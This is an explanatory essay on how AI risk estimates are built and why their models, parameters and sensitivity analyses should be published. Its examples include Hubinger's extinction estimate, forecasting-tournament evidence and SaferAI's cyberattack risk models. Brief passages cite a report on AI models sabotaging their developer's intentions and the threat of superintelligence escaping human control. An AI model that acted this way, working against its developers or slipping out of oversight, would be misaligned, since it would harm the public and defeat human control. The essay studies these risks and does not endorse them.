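# Publishing the Assumptions, Models and Sensitivity Analyses Behind AI Risk Estimates

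## What is an AI risk estimate made of?

An AI risk estimate is a statement of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause, or help to cause, a defined harm within a defined period. AI companies, academics and professional forecasters publish such estimates, and politicians quote them. Some concern losses on a familiar scale, such as a year of online fraud. The contested ones concern catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic, an attack that disables a country's infrastructure, or a future system that escapes human control. An estimate can be a probability, an expected harm (the average loss a risk would produce over many repetitions) or a verbal level such as "very low". People in the industry use "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", to mean an individual's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity.

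The best-known recent example comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Alignment science is research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On 8 September 2026, Hubinger replied on X to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a public warning that AI might kill everyone. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the estimate that made headlines: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

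### The parts of an estimate

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept of risk from safety engineering, which combines a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Readers can check a finished estimate for four parts: the harm, the period, the conditions under which the estimate holds, and the probability or verbal level. If any of the first three is missing, readers can't tell what the probability refers to.

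The harm is often the vaguest part. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society to others. The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. Experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the word means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years, so the two surveys' figures should not be compared directly.

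People can also misreport the period an estimate covers. Hubinger's estimate is for the decade ending in 2036. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes his post correctly but a few lines later restates the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which puts ten years of risk into about four.

The conditions include which AI systems the estimate covers, which safeguards are in place and what the rest of the world does meanwhile. MIT's experts answered for a "business as usual" world, in which companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI risks. Hubinger's headline sentence contains no condition, but he supplied one nearby. According to Gaydio, a British radio station, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that his worry was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise once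 AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" from the headline and added a different condition, "without proper safeguards", to the summary. A 10% chance of extinction if nobody develops adequate safeguards is a milder claim than a 10% chance that already allows for the possibility that somebody will.

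Sometimes two parts of an estimate change at once when it is repeated. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. That reading is understandable, because the interviewer had asked Amodei for a p(doom), but his answer mentioned neither extinction nor a period. If a specialist forecasting organisation can make this mistake, newspaper readers probably will too.

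The last part, the probability or verbal level, looks the simplest but can also mislead. "More than 10%" sets no upper limit, so both 11% and 90% satisfy it. Verbal levels are even less precise, since "very low" could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another unless the publisher defines a scale. Touzet and colleagues describe a compromise in which an organisation attaches numbers to verbal categories. The British government does this in its National Risk Register, where it plots bands of likelihood against bands of impact so that officials can compare a pandemic with a cyberattack.

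### What stands behind the number

Two estimates with the same wording can have very different bases. The simplest basis is a personal judgement, such as Hubinger's figure, where the word "personally" shows that the estimate is his own and not his employer's. A survey or forecast average combines many such judgements. For example, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 2%.

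Other estimates come from a causal model, which breaks the path to a harm into steps and gives each step a number. SaferAI, the research organisation where Touzet works, has built causal models of cyberattacks that involve AI. Finally, an estimate can be the conclusion of a written argument that assembles evidence in prose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own, against its intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

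Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of that report. His "above 10%" is consistent with its "very low", because the report covers models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 and his post covers whatever anyone builds by 2036. A reader who saw only those two phrases could easily suspect bad faith.

In practice the kinds of estimate overlap. A causal model needs a number for every step, and where no data exist the modellers ask experts, so those numbers depend on personal judgement. AI developers publish many capability test results, which are inputs to a risk model rather than risk estimates. As Touzet and colleagues put it, capabilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves. A test may show that an AI model can find flaws in software, but it leaves out who would misuse that ability, against whom, and with what result.

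### The vocabulary of risk models

A family that wants to know its chance of missing an early flight can illustrate each technical term.

A causal model is an explicit account of the steps from a hazard to a harm and how they combine. The family might write down that any one of three mishaps is enough to make them miss the flight: oversleeping, a traffic jam or a long security queue. In a model of a terrorist attack, the attacker usually has to succeed at every step.

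A parameter is a quantity in the model that needs a value, such as the chance of a jam on the motorway at five in the morning. A structural assumption is a choice about what the model contains and how its parts relate. The family may have left out the possibility that a passport has expired. They may also have treated the jam and the queue as unrelated, when a holiday weekend would cause both. Structural errors are harder to spot than parameter errors because people can argue at length about the traffic without ever thinking of the passport.

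If nobody has records for that road at that hour, the family can ask taxi drivers. Expert elicitation does this by a set procedure. The family ask each driver the same precise question, take the answers separately so that the loudest driver doesn't sway the others, and combine them by a rule chosen beforehand. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the inputs or the structure change. If the family have allowed two spare hours for the drive, a much more pessimistic estimate of the traffic barely changes their chance of missing the plane. A slightly lower estimate of the alarm clock's reliability changes it a lot, so they know to worry more about the alarm clock.

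A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. The family's version would start with the claim that leaving at four is good enough to catch this flight. Smaller claims would support it (the alarm works, the road is open, the passports are valid), each with its own evidence. Such an argument can reach its conclusion without giving a probability. Touzet and colleagues consider this a limitation because safety cases do not aim to cover every scenario or estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They think a safety case should draw on a risk model and cannot replace it. Most AI developers nonetheless publish arguments and verdicts, so the case for publishing the reasoning has to apply to written arguments as well as numbers.

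### What a reader can ask of a bare number

Hubinger's sentence is clearer than many forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' predictions for decades and found that many were too vague for anyone to mark right or wrong. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), his remedy was to tie a forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. The death of all humans within ten years is objective and has a deadline, but Harford notes that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test the forecast.

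A reader can still check the number against other estimates. Anyone who, like Hubinger, puts the chance of extinction by 2036 above 10% must give at least as high a chance to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, because extinction by 2036 would count as such a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave that catastrophe 2%. Hubinger and the typical expert on the panel therefore disagree by a factor of at least five, and different definitions can't explain the gap.

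Readers can't tell from the bare number why they disagree. Hubinger did not spell out how AI would wipe out humanity, as GDN Online observed, so a reader can't tell how likely he thinks superintelligence is by 2036, how likely people would be to lose control of it, or why losing control would kill everyone. These details matter even to someone who accepts the overall estimate. One person might reach 10% by thinking superintelligence is almost certain to arrive but usually harmless, and another by thinking it is unlikely to arrive but almost always fatal. If both learned that a laboratory would finish building a superintelligence next month, the first would have little reason to change the estimate, while the second should raise it to nearly 100%.

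Because the post gave no reasoning, commentators judged the number by who had given it. The post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found that people widely took it for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected some "PR and marketing" and said she would plead with investors to stay away if those were the company's values. Others trusted the number because of who gave it. In its first report on the post, Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but took them seriously, partly because the people giving them see models that the public does not. Within a day, the British politician Darren Jones cited the post in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

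Shendruk describes the figure as "a hunch with a percent sign" and complains that readers must trust the source rather than the method. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20%, partly agrees, and told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is making a wild guess. Listeners also cannot tell from the number alone how it is meant. Axios suggested that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving the same odds for the next generation of aircraft.

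But Shendruk goes further and argues that a method would improve nothing, because there are no data to put into it. If she is right, publishing the reasoning behind an estimate would only reveal guesswork. Her objection is strongest for extinction by systems that do not yet exist, and weaker for AI-assisted cybercrime, where attacks happen every day and people count them. Even pure guesswork becomes easier to criticise once its author has split it into steps, because a critic who knows about one step can dispute it without having a view on the overall risk.

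### Holding a publisher to account

Whether published reasoning makes anyone accountable depends on what accountability is. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the government of the European Union, the Dutch professor of public administration Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The duty can be informal or self-imposed, and the consequences can be as mild as bad publicity. But in Bovens's view, the possibility of some consequence separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Transparency alone is therefore not enough, because documents can be public without any particular body ever examining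 them.

Accountability, as Bovens defines it, concerns what an actor has already done. Making and publishing a risk estimate is conduct of this kind, so a company can answer today for how it arrived at "very low", whether or not the event it estimated ever happens.

By this measure, Hubinger's post drew many judgements and perhaps had some consequences, but it didn't explain the figure, and he owed no forum an explanation. Some researchers think the missing explanation matters most, and that a risk estimate makes its publisher accountable only when the causal model, expert judgements and sensitivity analysis are published with it. Bovens's definition leaves room for doubt, since a publisher could release all of that and still answer to nobody.

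## Why can events not show whether a catastrophe estimate was right?

To hold a publisher to account for a catastrophe estimate, a forum needs to be able to find errors in it. The forum can check most forecasts by waiting to see what happens, but waiting won't test an estimate of a rare catastrophe in time. It therefore has to look for errors in the reasoning, which it can do only if the reasoning is public.

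Errors in a catastrophe estimate need to be found in advance because making companies pay for the disasters they cause doesn't work for the largest ones. It can work for an oil spill, even if nobody ever finds a mistake in the company's estimate. But no company could pay for an epidemic that killed hundreds of millions, and an extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Without a way to find errors in advance, people rely on the reputation of whoever gave the number, as they did with Hubinger's post.

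### What quiet years can show

Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and ten years pass without one. If the risk is constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, under the first estimate and 0.999^10, or about 99.0%, under the second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.91. A reader who initially thought each analyst equally likely to be the one who is right would now give the first a 48% chance, down from 50%.

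Suppose one estimate puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the likelihood ratio of the higher estimate to the lower by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. It would take about 330 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% to the same standard would take about 3,300 years. In practice, nobody will observe the same risk for even ten years, because developers keep releasing more capable systems.

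A catastrophe would be more informative, but not decisive. One in the first year would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1, still short of 20 to 1. It would also come too late to correct decisions people had already based on the lower estimate.

Even these calculations assume that the forecast doesn't affect what happens. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on how to judge intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note that a sound warning can look wrong because people acted on it, and they give the still-disputed example of the Y2K computer bug. If a high estimate leads governments to add safeguards, the lack of a catastrophe may be a result of the estimate rather than evidence against it. MIT's experts made their forecasts conditional on a "business as usual" world, so once governments add new protections, no event can show whether those forecasts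 were right.

Years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence about whether an estimate was right, but people may give them too much weight. The psychologists Baron and Hershey found in 1988 that people rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a preregistered replication of their work. A company that has released ten models without disaster will probably look like a good judge of risk, however it estimated that risk.

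A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is also unlikely to show whether they overstate very small risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, each would need to make roughly a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher. The number is so large largely because they answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation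 lowers the requirement to about a hundred thousand, which is still far more than any human forecaster will answer.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

If events can't expose a bad estimate, readers can only check the argument behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows why this matters most when the estimate is very low. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they assume their own argument is sound, but readers want a probability that accounts for the chance that it isn't.

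Let X be "the catastrophe happens" and A be "the argument is sound". X must happen either with A true or with A false, so its probability is the sum of those two cases: P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A)P(A), where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The same goes for the other case, so

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

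The experts' figure is P(X|A). Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change even if the experts refined their figure to one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^-40, which is far smaller than any believable chance of a mistake in the physics.

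The rule matters most for verdicts like "very low". Suppose a developer's argument supports a risk of 1 in 100,000, but a reader thinks the argument has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The reader should put the risk at about 6 in 100,000, six times the developer's figure. With the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one, Hubinger's "above 10%" would barely change.

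Ord and colleagues collected some error rates that help estimate the chance that an argument is flawed. In one statistical model, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription. None of these rates comes from AI, but they suggest that the chance of a flaw is higher than 1 in 1,000 for most arguments. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use for the risk if the argument is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same problem, since no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong. The corrected figure is therefore a guess, but a publisher who claims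 one in a billion still has to explain why the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk if there is one, should be smaller than that.

Ord and colleagues divide the flaws in an estimate into those of theory, model and calculation. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed this wrong structural assumption, but a reader with a list of the reactions in the model could have asked about the missing one.

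An outsider once found such an omission in a risk estimate for a particle collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. The safety report's central study put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far larger than the estimate itself. The case for safety rested partly on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars.

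After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the original study's safety argument. Observers can only live on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom, who had not written the study, found the gap by examining its reasoning. Five years without a catastrophe had not revealed it. Their repaired argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original study had claimed, so a flaw in an argument doesn't prove that its conclusion is too optimistic. The gap also affects the calculation about quiet years. If the catastrophe is extinction, anyone alive to count the years will find that they were all quiet, so the count may be even weaker evidence than a ratio of 0.91 implies.

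A second, independent argument can reduce the danger of hidden flaws in the first. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't could not lose their electric charge, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars ruled out a fast-growing black hole. The safety case would fail only if all three arguments were wrong. Readers need to see what each argument assumes to judge whether they are independent.

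### Does answering for your reasoning improve your judgement?

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a judgement, from outcome accountability, in which they answer only for the result. Publishing the reasoning behind an estimate lets others hold its author to process accountability. The evidence is mixed on whether process accountability also makes people better at estimating.

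Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability weakens biases, has no effect on them, or makes them worse. Tetlock and Mellers give examples of accountability making people take contrary evidence more seriously, and of it making them defensive and more committed to failing projects. The audience and the timing seem to matter. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, people think in a more complex and self-critical way when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to an unknown audience. A developer that writes up its reasons after deciding to release a model does so too late for this effect.

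Most of the early experiments lasted a single session and used problems with known answers. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment closer to real forecasting in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. For ten months, 1,850 people with the same training answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015. The researchers told roughly a third of them that only accuracy would count, another third that only the quality of their reasoning would, and the rest that both would count equally. Part of the reasoning grade came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the written explanations were.

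The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and a person who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. The average forecast of the accuracy group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the reasoning group 0.33, and the accuracy group's lead over the reasoning group grew over the season. Forecasters who were not held accountable for anything scored 0.41. That comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited them separately.

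The explanations still helped other people. Readers changed their forecasts after reading 10.6% of the reasoning group's explanations and 8.2% of the accuracy group's. These changes brought them closer to the truth 85% of the time, and their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. This is some of the best evidence that publishing reasons helps readers, even if writing for a grade on reasoning doesn't help the author.

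But every question in the tournament had an answer within months, and the accuracy group won by using new scores it received about three times a month. Nobody can give that feedback to someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments and found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on simple tasks by about one. The size of these effects is doubtful because results varied greatly within each group and only three experiments used simple tasks. The three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) support the general pattern, since process accountability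 improved simple judgements but its advantage did not carry over to complex ones. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) reports the opposite, as a focus on process helped managers make better decisions about which projects to fund, a fairly complex task.

Disclosure might make the people who estimate the risk from a new AI system more honest, but it can't be relied on to make them more accurate, because the judgement is so complex. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments on behalf of someone else. Those who expected to explain their decision process took fewer gambles that favoured themselves at the other person's expense than those who expected to explain the result. A company that assesses its own product is in a similar position, because it profits from the release while others share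 the danger.

Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which an organisation puts up "Potemkin-village facades" of rigour to deflect awkward questions. They suggest adding some accountability for outcomes, which for catastrophes means finding smaller outcomes to check.

### Testing the parts of a model

One objection to the four-step argument is that researchers can test a model of a catastrophe without one occurring, by testing the model's parts or its predictions about smaller events. For example, astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often an impact large enough to threaten civilisation occurs.

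The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe today's systems, while the concern is about later ones.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes more promising methods. One is backtesting, in which modellers apply their model to past years and compare its output with what happened. This suits cybercrime better than epidemics, but sources disagree widely about how much damage cyberattacks did, and public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether an attacker used AI. Researchers also need to observe attacks made without AI as a baseline, which will become harder as criminals adopt it.

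The other method is the uplift trial, in which researchers give one group access to an AI model and compare its performance on a task, such as a hacking challenge, with that of a group without access. Jackson and colleagues propose checking a risk model's parameters against such results. Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 5% to 10%, but a trial shows an increase to 25%. If the risk model multiplies the chances of the steps together, researchers have learned, without anyone being attacked, that its estimate for that attack is too low by a factor of 2.5.

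A trial like this tests one parameter. It doesn't show how many people would attempt the attack, how defenders would respond, or whether the model has left out an easier route. Internal checks, such as whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays stable, can't answer those questions either. So partial tests can show that an estimate is wrong, but passing them is far from enough to show that it is right.

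The objection shows that events have some use. It also strengthens the case for disclosure, because an outsider can compare a trial with a parameter only if the publisher has revealed the parameter's value and how it affects the result.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of Shendruk's complaint about hunches with percent signs. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deducing the answer from a reliable theory, or asking for trust in a subjective judgement. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, and no theory predicts how technology and governments will develop, so forecasters can offer only their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such probabilities should not guide public policy.

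Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other forecasting questions) put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor looked through the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, without quantitative models of what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

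Publishing the reasoning does not answer this objection, since an explanation can't supply missing evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor could raise the objection only because the Institute had published the forecasters' rationales, which they read and found thin. Although they reject the numbers, they praise the tournament for its transparency and want every forecast to come with a clear account of its process and evidence.

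Whether policymakers should ignore such estimates is a separate dispute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against launching had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but someone still had to decide. On this view, rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that probabilities also let people track who forecasts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that sort, which resolve often enough to be scored.

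Their own recommendations also depend on risk judgements. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented below the essay that people who distrust all estimates of a risk can hardly be confident about what would raise it, which seems right. Their political argument is stronger. They argue that governments should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants burdensome restrictions must justify the probabilities behind them. They apply this requirement to high estimates, but their doubts about evidence apply equally to low ones. A developer that releases a model because it judges the risk of catastrophe "very low" has no past catastrophes or settled theory to rely on either.

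### Who has to see the reasoning

The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that someone must examine the reasoning to saying that the reasoning must be public. An independent auditor with full access and the freedom to report could find many of the same errors. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured publishing general findings but sharing detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies, because a detailed model of an attack might help an attacker.

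One reason to publish more widely is that a flaw may be found by someone nobody would have thought to appoint. A laboratory choosing reviewers for a collider, for example, might well have left out a philosopher. Another is that a government that acts on an estimate has to explain itself to the public, and as Narayanan and Kapoor note, that explanation must come from the forecaster. These reasons don't require a developer to publish instructions for an attack. Some of the workshop's participants suggested that the structure of a risk model may often be more useful to share than its raw parameter values, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. An outsider with only the structure could look for a missing step, but could not recalculate the estimate.

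## What must be published for an outsider to rebuild an estimate?

To rebuild an estimate, an outsider must be able to reproduce the figure from the publisher's materials, then alter one input and see how the figure changes. Few publishers of AI risk estimates make this possible. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which the research centre GovAI released in July 2026, notes that several AI companies test their systems for hacking skills but that few published risk models explain how those skills might cause harm.

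### A disclosure list

Each item in the table below lets a reader find a different kind of error.

| What to publish | What a reader can find with it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim: the harm, the period, the conditions and the point of comparison | An "increase" with no stated starting point, or a figure that could refer to several different harms |
| The scenarios included and left out, with reasons | A missing route to harm, or a selection that favours one answer |
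| The causal structure | A step that is missing, unnecessary or counted twice |
| Each parameter's value, range and source | An outdated, misread or unsupported input |
| Assumptions about dependence | Inputs treated as separate although one cause drives them all |
| The rule for combining inputs | A result that comes from the arithmetic and not from the evidence |
| The code | A difference between the method described and the calculation performed |
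| The version history | An unexplained change to an input, a definition or a threshold |
| The conditions that would void the estimate | An estimate still in use after its assumptions have failed |

Companies often get the first item wrong. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, examined the thresholds at which AI companies say a model's hacking abilities would call for stronger safeguards. Many of the thresholds depend on words the companies don't define, such as "meaningful" and "material". Many also compare a new model with earlier AI systems rather than with what people could do without AI. If each of five successive models raises the risk by 20% over the one before, each increase looks modest, but the risk ends up at about two and a half times its original level.

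Stating a claim in numbers makes its errors easier to detect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, the modelers know that something needs review.

Version history matters because publishers can change a standard without explaining why. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber operations. OpenAI later removed this test, and Jackson and colleagues report that the reason is unknown. A reader who saw only the current framework wouldn't know that the company had once proposed a numerical threshold.

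In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors for something similar. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out how chains of failures could damage a reactor core and how likely each chain is. In the version for AI, assessors record the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that one failed assumption about a system's behaviour or its safeguards can invalidate a whole assessment, and that current methods often leave such assumptions unstated. The assessors' records would supply much of the information on parameters, sources and voiding conditions in the disclosure list, provided that the developer published them with the report card.

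Wisakanto and colleagues prefer coarse bands, each covering perhaps a factor of ten, to the precise probabilities of a fully numerical model, which would suggest knowledge that nobody has. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood formula multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if someone does. If an assessor can place each of these chances only within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere within a factor of a thousand. Assessors who publish bands therefore need to publish the rule for combining them, just as they would with precise numbers.

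Wisakanto and colleagues also put more effort into finding scenarios. Assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can access, and ask what harm each could lead to. This should make assessors less likely to miss a scenario, although Murray and colleagues think it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Most of the list also applies to written safety arguments. The parameters become pieces of evidence, and the combining rule becomes the reasoning that leads from the smaller claims to the main one. Outsiders need to check that reasoning even when every smaller claim looks strong. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining confidence in such claims often assume independence without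 good grounds, so anyone publishing a written argument should state which claims could fail together.

### How SaferAI built its cyber models

In December 2025, SaferAI made one of the first attempts to publish most of the items on the list for an AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and published the numbers so that experts could "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

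Their method has six steps. They choose the attack scenarios, break each one into factors, and estimate those factors for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI. They then pick test results that indicate what an AI model can do, ask experts how the factors would change if criminals had a model with those results, and combine the answers into an estimate of yearly damage in dollars.

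The nine scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The seven in between are the theft of company data, the theft of login details for resale, attacks that knock websites offline, ransomware attacks on small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common, removed unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference.

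The last rule affects the meaning of one of the main results. The models suggest that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This doesn't mean that AI increases the risk of seven in nine kinds of cyberattack, because the authors had already excluded attacks that they expected AI to help with very little. Readers can see this only because the authors published their selection rules.

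Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the paper divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives. The model of ransomware against small firms uses 11 of them, and the paper explains why the other three were left out. One was judged to be something attackers could manage without, and the other two were excluded mainly to avoid counting the same difficulty twice.

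An attack succeeds only if every step does. If s₁ to sₙ are the successes of the individual steps, then

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each term is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Multiplying these terms is valid whether or not the steps are independent, contrary to a common objection. The difficulty is getting the right inputs. Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume only that the previous step had worked, which is enough if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. As they acknowledge, real attackers may take the steps in a different order or repeat some, so the experts had to allow for that in their heads.

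Dependence between the four main factors is harder to handle. Murray and colleagues say that a better chance of success might attract more attackers. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success, and the extra profit doubles the number of attackers. The damage then rises fourfold, but a modeller who overlooks the link will predict that it only doubles. The experts may have allowed for this when they estimated the number of attackers, but an outsider can't tell from the formula whether they did. A modeller could instead ask experts for the total damage. This would let them weigh such effects together and might be more accurate, but an outsider couldn't recalculate anything from their answer.

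### From ranges to a result

Experts gave a range as well as a best guess for each factor, and the authors turned each range into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value is. For the chance of success at a step they used the beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they used the PERT distribution, which has a lowest possible value a, a most likely value m and a highest possible value b. Its mean is

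(a + 4m + b) / 6

The mean can differ a lot from the most likely value. In the small-firm ransomware model without AI, the most likely number of gangs is 10, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 1 and 40. If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6, or 13.5. An outsider who multiplied the most likely values would therefore get a lower answer than one who multiplied the means, even with the same published inputs.

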